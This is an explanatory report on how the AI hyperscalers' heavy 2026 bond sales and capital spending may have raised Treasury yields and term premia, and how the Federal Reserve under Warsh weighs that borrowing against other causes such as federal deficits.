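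Chittum attributes Alphabet's fall mainly to its older business, Google Search. Search revenue grew by 12%, when analysts had expected 15%, and some investors feared that AI was taking its customers. Amazon fell by about 7% the same evening after missing forecasts for revenue and earnings. Microsoft, which beat its forecasts, had risen by about 4% in late trading the day before. Alphabet and Amazon fell despite lower Treasury yields. Both had also reported negative free cash flow, so investors may have been worried about funding as well. The two concerns are hard to separate, because a company whose main business weakens has less cash for data centers and has to borrow more.

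### The fall of 5 November

The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November, a bigger one-day drop than on 5 June, but news reports attributed it mainly to fear that governments would restrict data centers after the midterm elections. Tighter financing was a secondary worry, mostly about smaller firms.

Rising Treasury yields don't explain the fall, because the ten-year yield was 4.84% that day, down from 4.94% on 30 October. Restrictions would hurt AI companies however cheaply they could borrow, because a company can't sell computing from a data center it isn't allowed to build. They could also make it harder for a small developer to borrow, since lenders are unlikely to advance much money for a site that might never get a permit, while Alphabet could keep its cash and wait.

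On days like that, selling of technology stocks may push yields down, as it probably did on 4 December, because investors often put some of the money into Treasuries.

A single correlation between yields and technology shares would be a poor measure of how rates affect AI companies. Yields tend to rise as shares fall when the market is reacting to news about inflation or the Fed, but the two tend to move together when the news is about growth or AI profits. A correlation over a whole year averages both kinds of day, so it could be close to zero even if shares reacted strongly every time the news was about interest rates.

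### Did heavy borrowers do worse?

Comparing companies with different amounts of debt removes much of this confusion. Oracle, the hyperscaler that depends most on lenders, fits the June argument. By 10 September its shares had fallen about 22% since the start of the year, while the S&P 500 index of large companies had risen about 11%. Yet its shares rose about 4% in late trading that day, after it reported $125 billion of debt and quarterly capex more than three times that of a year earlier. Its revenue and profit had beaten forecasts.

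The comparison fits the stronger companies less well. Alphabet sold more than three times as many bonds as Meta in Brill's count for 2026, on top of its huge share sale. Even so, Alphabet's shares had done far better than Meta's by late June.

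## Whether AI borrowing raises interest rates, and how the Fed weighs it

Four companies sold more than $200 billion of bonds in eleven months, and borrowing on that scale may push up the Treasury yields on which their own borrowing costs depend. At his press conference on 16 September 2026, Warsh said that the hyperscalers were raising money, that "the competition for capital is real", and that this competition partly explained the rise in yields, according to Roytburg.

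Economists usually use "crowding out" to describe a government that borrows so much that companies have to pay more for credit or go without. Jurrien Timmer of the fund manager Fidelity calls the 2026 version "reverse crowding out" because companies are now raising the government's costs (Ma, 2026, *AI hyperscalers are 'reverse crowding' the Treasury*). The worry goes back at least to January, when Torsten Slok of Apollo asked who would buy all the new corporate bonds. Wall Street estimates for the year's investment-grade bond sales then ran as high as $2.25 trillion, according to Fortune (2026), and the federal government had just borrowed $601 billion in three months. By mid-August, many investors and analysts agreed that AI debt was straining the market's ability to absorb new bonds (National Mortgage News, 2026, *AI is driving up treasury yields*).

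### Bond supply and investment demand

AI could raise interest rates in two ways, and only one of them depends on borrowing.

According to the bond-supply argument, large sales of long-term corporate bonds raise the term premium because investors must be persuaded to hold more long-term debt. If Amazon or Alphabet sells $5–6 billion of 30-year bonds, it competes for money from the same pension funds, insurers and asset managers that buy 30-year Treasuries, as TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* explains. Other buyers want the company's credit spread but not the interest-rate risk, so they sell Treasuries of the same maturity as a hedge, which leaves more Treasuries for other investors to hold.

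The investment argument is that AI companies push up interest rates by competing with other businesses for real resources such as chips, power equipment and construction work. If total spending exceeds what the economy can produce, inflation rises unless the Fed keeps its rate high enough to discourage some of the other spending. In that case the neutral rate has risen, and investors who notice will expect higher short-term rates for as long as the boom lasts. This would happen even if the hyperscalers paid for everything in cash.

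Analysts expected $790 billion of capex in 2026, $386 billion more than in 2025. The increase equals about 1.2% of an economy of roughly $31 trillion. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the increase goes to imports and foreign sites, and that a one-point rise in interest rates reduces other spending by 1% of the economy. The Fed would then have to keep rates about 0.6 percentage points higher to offset the extra demand. If that lasted three years, the ten-year yield would rise by just under 0.2 points, because expected rates for the other seven years wouldn't change. If other spending were half as sensitive to rates, both increases would double.

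| | Bond supply | Investment demand |
|---|---|---|
| Expected short-term rates | Little change | Rise |
| Term premium | Rises | Little change |
| Real yields | Rise | Rise |
| Expected inflation | Little change | Little change if the Fed responds |
| AI companies' credit spreads | Probably widen too | No direct effect |
| If companies paid in cash | Most of the effect disappears | The effect remains |

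Both arguments imply higher real yields, so the rise in real yields during 2026 doesn't favor either one. Wealth Professional's *AI just sold more bonds in eight months* puts US 30-year real yields at about 3%, close to an 18-year high, and cites a Reuters report that called AI borrowing a leading force behind the climb. But real yields in Britain and Germany were also near their highest in more than a decade. That could mean AI companies were competing for capital worldwide, or that investors everywhere were reacting to government deficits. The term premium and expected short-term rates are more informative, though analysts have to estimate both.

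### How much long-term debt AI adds

The dollar value of the hyperscalers' bonds understates their effect on the market because the bonds have such long maturities. At a 5% yield, a 30-year bond loses about twice as much value as a ten-year bond when rates rise, so $10 billion of 30-year Meta bonds carries about as much interest-rate risk as $20 billion of ten-year Treasuries. Analysts convert bonds of all maturities into "ten-year equivalents" in this way and call the total "duration supply."

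In February 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas economists De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls applied this method in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*. They converted Wall Street's forecast of about $300 billion of investment-grade AI bonds for the year into as much as $360 billion of ten-year equivalents, about an eighth of what the Treasury would supply. By June, Srini Ramaswamy put the share at roughly 15% and told Reuters it was "a huge number."

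Some of the supply reaches the market through swaps rather than long-term bonds. Private lenders usually want a floating rate and data center owners want a fixed one, so the owners borrow at a floating rate and swap the payments for fixed ones. The bank on the other side then has the same exposure as an investor in a long bond, and it will try to pass it on. Market participants told the Dallas economists that such swaps may have added $50 billion or more of ten-year equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025. The Treasury sold $540 billion of ten-year notes in the year to June, so $50 billion is more than a third of an average quarter's sales.

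AI companies can add to the interest-rate risk, or duration, that investors must hold even when their bonds only replace those of other borrowers. Banks and other financial companies, which sold about 38% of investment-grade bonds in 2025, generally prefer to owe a floating rate. They therefore use swaps to receive a fixed rate and pay a floating one, which takes interest-rate risk off the market. If a $1 billion hyperscaler bond replaces a $1 billion bank bond of the same maturity, the amount of corporate debt is unchanged, but without the bank's offsetting swap, investors have more long-term risk to hold.

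Two things offset some of the upward pressure on US interest rates. More than a third of the roughly $170 billion of bonds that hyperscalers had sold by 26 June were in currencies other than the dollar, according to Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026). A European insurer that buys Alphabet's euro bonds might otherwise have bought German government debt, not Treasuries. Other American companies also sold unusually few 30-year bonds. Karoui calculates that, excluding hyperscalers, 30-year debt made up less than 10% of investment-grade supply, the lowest share in several years.

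### Evidence that bond sales move Treasury yields

The most direct test comes from AMRO, an organization that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. Its economists Leilei Lu and Fan (Dora) Xia looked at daily market movements from January 2023 to October 2026 and compared the days on which a hyperscaler announced new bonds with all other days. They left out two deals that coincided with major economic data, along with two Microsoft bond exchanges, which left 14 deals. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) gives the results:

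| Measure | Extra change on announcement days (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 3.8 |
| Real yield | 3.1 |
| Term premium | 2.5 |
| Expected inflation | Not statistically significant |
| Expected short-term rates | Not statistically significant |

The bond-supply argument predicts this pattern. Lu and Xia also think the rise in real yields may reflect investors' view of how much investment the AI boom will need. The test is a poor check on that idea because companies usually announce spending plans on earnings calls rather than when they sell bonds.

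The estimated effect of 3.8 basis points is small and uncertain. If the ten-year yield typically moves by about 6 basis points a day, an average over 14 days could easily be off by 3 in either direction, so the true effect might be less than 1 basis point or as much as 7. How long it lasts matters even more. If all fourteen increases had been permanent, they would add up to 53 basis points, a large part of the rise in yields since 2025. But the AMRO economists cite research from the Bank for International Settlements suggesting that the effect of a deal soon fades. That would make sense if much of it came from hedging, since investors who sell Treasuries as a hedge may buy them back later.

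Studies of announcement days could also miss some of the effect, because investors often know that a large deal is coming. The biggest adjustment may come when they raise their forecast for the whole year's borrowing, and studies of individual deals cannot detect that.

The Dallas economists also compared Treasury yields with the fixed rates on swaps. Treasury yields should rise relative to swap rates if the Treasury sells more long bonds, and fall relative to them if data center owners sign more swaps. Either change should raise 30-year yields relative to 10-year yields. De Vere and colleagues found that the gap between 10- and 30-year yields had become more sensitive to the term premium on all three measures they used, while the gap between 30-year Treasuries and swaps had become less sensitive on two of them. They read this as a sign of new duration supply from outside the Treasury. The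 evidence is indirect, because bank regulation and Fed policy also move swap rates, and it predates most of the 2026 rise in yields.

Pound Sterling Live reports that the British bank Lloyds found a link over periods of 20 days or more. The extra spread on long hyperscaler bonds tended to move before the real interest rate that investors expected for five to ten years ahead. AI borrowing may have been pushing up real rates, or credit investors may react to the same news a few weeks sooner.

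### The argument from steady spreads

Ed Yardeni, a veteran Wall Street economist, sees evidence of crowding out in corporate bond spreads, which hadn't widened despite heavy borrowing. American companies sold about $1.36 trillion of investment-grade bonds from January to July, 27% more than a year earlier, according to Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition*. (Ma attributes a total of $1.7 trillion to Yardeni for the same months, with the same growth rate.) So much new debt would normally force companies to pay wider spreads, so Yardeni concluded that Treasury yields had risen instead: "Capital flowing into corporate bonds is capital not flowing into Treasuries."

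His evidence on who was buying is more persuasive. Over the previous 12 months, private foreign investors bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds and $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds. Foreign central banks and finance ministries were also becoming less willing to buy Treasuries.

But steady corporate spreads don't show that AI caused the rise in Treasury yields. Spreads could also have stayed steady if yields had risen only because of the war and the Fed. And although spreads were steady for the corporate market as a whole, the AI companies' own spreads had widened considerably by the summer.

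MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) uses that widening to argue the opposite. When the most creditworthy technology companies paid almost no more than the government to borrow, an investor could treat their bonds as a near substitute for Treasuries. As the spreads moved toward normal investment-grade levels, the bonds became a different product and competed less directly with Treasuries. MSCI allows for two exceptions. Funds that track a broad bond index buy both corporate bonds and Treasuries, so the two still compete directly for those funds' money. AI borrowing could also become so large that it raises yields on all debt, regardless of who usually buys it.

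The market for corporate bonds is also too small to replace Treasuries. Yulia Alekseeva of MissionSquare Investments told Axios that the "flood of corporate supply" was putting upward pressure on long-term yields, but she didn't expect investors to leave Treasuries altogether. Many institutions limit how much credit risk they take. Demand at Treasury auctions had weakened only slightly. The ratio of bids to bonds sold at 20- and 30-year auctions drifted lower during 2026 but stayed within its historical range, according to BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand*.

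### Why many investors blame other causes

PIMCO thinks the claims about AI are overstated. Karoui uses a San Francisco Fed model to break down the 51-basis-point rise in the ten-year yield between 27 February, just before the war with Iran began, and 27 May. Higher expected short-term rates accounted for 38 basis points and a higher term premium for 13. Even if AI bonds had caused the whole increase in the term premium, they would explain only about a quarter of the rise in the yield.

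That is good evidence against a large bond-supply effect in the spring. It is much weaker evidence against an effect from investment demand, which works through expected short-term rates and would therefore be included in the 38 basis points. Investors who expected the Fed to raise rates because of oil prices would look the same in this model as those who expected it because of data centers. The comparison also ends in May, four months before the ten-year yield reached 5.29%. Karoui rules out a larger effect by then, but not a later one. The average duration of the main bond indexes was still well below its peak after the pandemic.

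Axios and many of the investors it covers rank federal debt ahead of AI borrowing as a cause of higher interest rates. The deficit was on track for $2 trillion in the fiscal year, about nine times what the hyperscalers raised from bonds in the first eleven months of 2026. Debt held by the public is close to 100% of GDP, and the Kansas City Fed's *Higher Treasury Supply Is Likely to Put Upward Pressure on Interest Rates* notes that the Congressional Budget Office expects the ratio to keep rising. During the railroad boom of the late 1800s, which people often compare with the AI boom, the government was reducing its borrowing after the Civil War, whereas now the government and the companies are both borrowing more.

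Deficits account for most of the supply of long-term debt, but AI borrowing makes up a much larger share of the recent increase than of the total. *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields*, a newsletter by ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS (2026), reports that the Financial Times' Alphaville blog compared duration supply in 2026 with the same part of 2025 and found that hyperscalers made up about half of the increase. Alphaville also found that the Treasury market was still growing faster than the corporate bond market, and concluded that AI borrowing was too small to be the main reason yields rose. These findings are compatible, because the hyperscalers may have caused half of an increase that was small compared with the debt investors already held.

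The newsletter also disputes the idea behind Yardeni's remark, that a dollar lent to Amazon is a dollar the Treasury can't have. Amazon spends the money it borrows, and the people and companies it pays can put that money into Treasuries. Banks can also create new deposits by lending. The limits may instead be investors' willingness to hold long bonds at current prices and the supply of electricity, workers and factories that AI companies need. This objection is consistent with the Dallas and AMRO research, which is about duration risk, not a fixed pool of savings.

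Baird-Remba (2026) reported in *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* that experts were still debating in mid-November how AI debt affects rates, as insurers and pension funds bought more of it. The PIMCO and AMRO figures are both compatible with a lasting increase of 10 or 20 basis points from bond supply, and also with an effect close to zero. Warsh's view that AI borrowing is "partly" responsible for the rise is defensible, but the evidence doesn't support blaming it for most of the rise.

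### What yields did when new AI models came out

If investors thought AI would make the economy grow much faster, news that the technology is better than expected should raise long-term real yields. People who expect to be richer have less reason to save, and companies have more reason to invest. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* by examining US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024.

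Yields usually fell, with the largest declines at long maturities. The declines lasted for weeks and appeared in ordinary Treasuries, inflation-protected Treasuries and corporate bonds. In the economists' model, falling yields mean that investors either lowered their forecasts for consumption growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, such as a catastrophe or an economy in which almost nothing is scarce. Greater uncertainty about ordinary growth did not seem to explain the declines.

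This result counts against the view that optimism about AI has already raised the neutral rate, but it is weaker evidence about 2026. Investors learn something about what AI can do from a new model, but they learn how much money companies will need from a new bond or a larger capex plan. The releases in the study also came before the hyperscalers began borrowing heavily in late 2025. Investors can expect slower growth in spending after an impressive model release, for instance if they fear job losses, even while the construction boom behind AI pushes rates up.

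### The Fed's dilemma

A data center adds to demand as soon as a company starts building it, but it adds to the economy's capacity only after it opens and its customers learn to use it well. Suppose AI construction raises total spending by 1% this year, and the finished data centers raise capacity by 1% in three years. Until then, spending exceeds capacity and inflation tends to rise. The Fed has to decide how much of that inflation to accept while it waits for gains that might be larger or smaller than companies expect.

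In August, Warsh told the central bankers' conference in Jackson Hole that "ever-expanding pools of capital" were going into AI infrastructure. His prepared remarks in September cited strong productivity growth and capital investment as evidence that the economy was strengthening, which was a reason to raise rates. He said that the Fed's two goals, stable prices and high employment, were not in conflict. Over the longer run, though, he expects AI to let the economy produce more, which would help bring inflation down.

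The boom's effect on prices was already showing up in the Fed's own documents. Its staff listed more expensive technology goods among the causes of August's inflation, and ActionForex's headline on the October minutes tied the prospect of further rate rises to AI's effect on prices. Rising share prices also add to demand, because people spend more when their investments are worth more. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the global economy*, find that the boom has produced sizable wealth effects of this kind, though their size differs between countries.

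Even if AI lowers inflation later, interest rates may not fall. Higher productivity holds prices down by letting companies produce more at the same cost. But it also raises the neutral rate, because it increases the return on investment and leads people to expect higher incomes. The Fed could therefore have to keep its policy rate above its old level even with inflation at 2%.

The right response for the Fed also depends on how AI is raising rates. If heavy bond sales have raised the term premium, mortgages and business loans become more expensive without any action by the Fed, so it can raise its own rate less. If AI investment has raised the neutral rate, a given policy rate restrains the economy less, and the Fed has to raise it more. Warsh blamed AI borrowing for part of the rise in yields but still didn't consider financial conditions restrictive, which suggests that he didn't think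 the higher yields had removed the need for the Fed to tighten.

Rate increases are also an inefficient way to restrain this boom. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described AI companies as "almost yield-agnostic" because they expect such high returns that "they don't really care what they're paying," Ma reports. If he is right, the Fed can offset their spending only by discouraging spending by everyone else. The Chicago Fed estimated that housing is among the types of spending most responsive to rates, so some of that offset would come from families putting off buying a house.

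The Fed has set up an internal task force on AI, which is due to report by the end of 2026. Warsh said it would study the implications for future policy but gave no details.

### Can AI borrowing feed on itself?

Higher yields make the next bond more expensive to issue, so a company may have to borrow more to cover its interest, which could raise yields again. This feedback loop is too weak to matter at the hyperscalers.

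Suppose a year of AI borrowing raises Treasury yields by 20 basis points, a high estimate given the evidence. If the companies sell $400 billion of bonds the following year, they will owe an extra $800 million a year in interest. Even if they borrowed the full $800 million, their borrowing would rise by 0.2%, and any further increase caused by that extra borrowing would be smaller still.

The same 20 basis points would cost the government far more, eventually adding $62 billion a year in interest on the about $31 trillion of debt held by the public. The increase would come gradually, as the Treasury replaced maturing bonds. Jonathan Hill of Barclays told Reuters that higher yields raise the cost of servicing the debt, so the government sells more bonds to pay for it, and yields may rise further. In that case, AI companies' borrowing would have helped raise Treasury yields a second time, by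 increasing the federal interest bill. An extra $62 billion is only 3% of a $2 trillion deficit, but it is more than a quarter of what the hyperscalers raised from bonds in the first eleven months of 2026.

The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others. A rise in Treasury yields raises the cost of a new bond almost by definition, unless the spread narrows at the same time. There is also good evidence that heavy borrowing widened the AI companies' own spreads, because they widened most at the maturities where the companies sold the most bonds. The evidence that AI bonds raise Treasury yields comes mainly from 14 announcement days and one indirect test with swap rates. The claim that AI investment raises the neutral rate is supported by sound theory and fits a pattern in real yields, but nobody has separated AI's contribution from that of the deficit, the war or ordinary growth.

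The least certain question is whether higher costs will eventually slow the borrowing, as MSCI expects. MSCI also notes that banks buy default insurance to stay within their limits on lending to any one company, and that for most hyperscalers the price of this insurance has risen even faster than spreads. Banks may therefore have little room to do more business with these companies. If Bessent is right that the companies hardly care what they pay to borrow, limits on how much lenders will provide would slow AI borrowing sooner than higher costs would.
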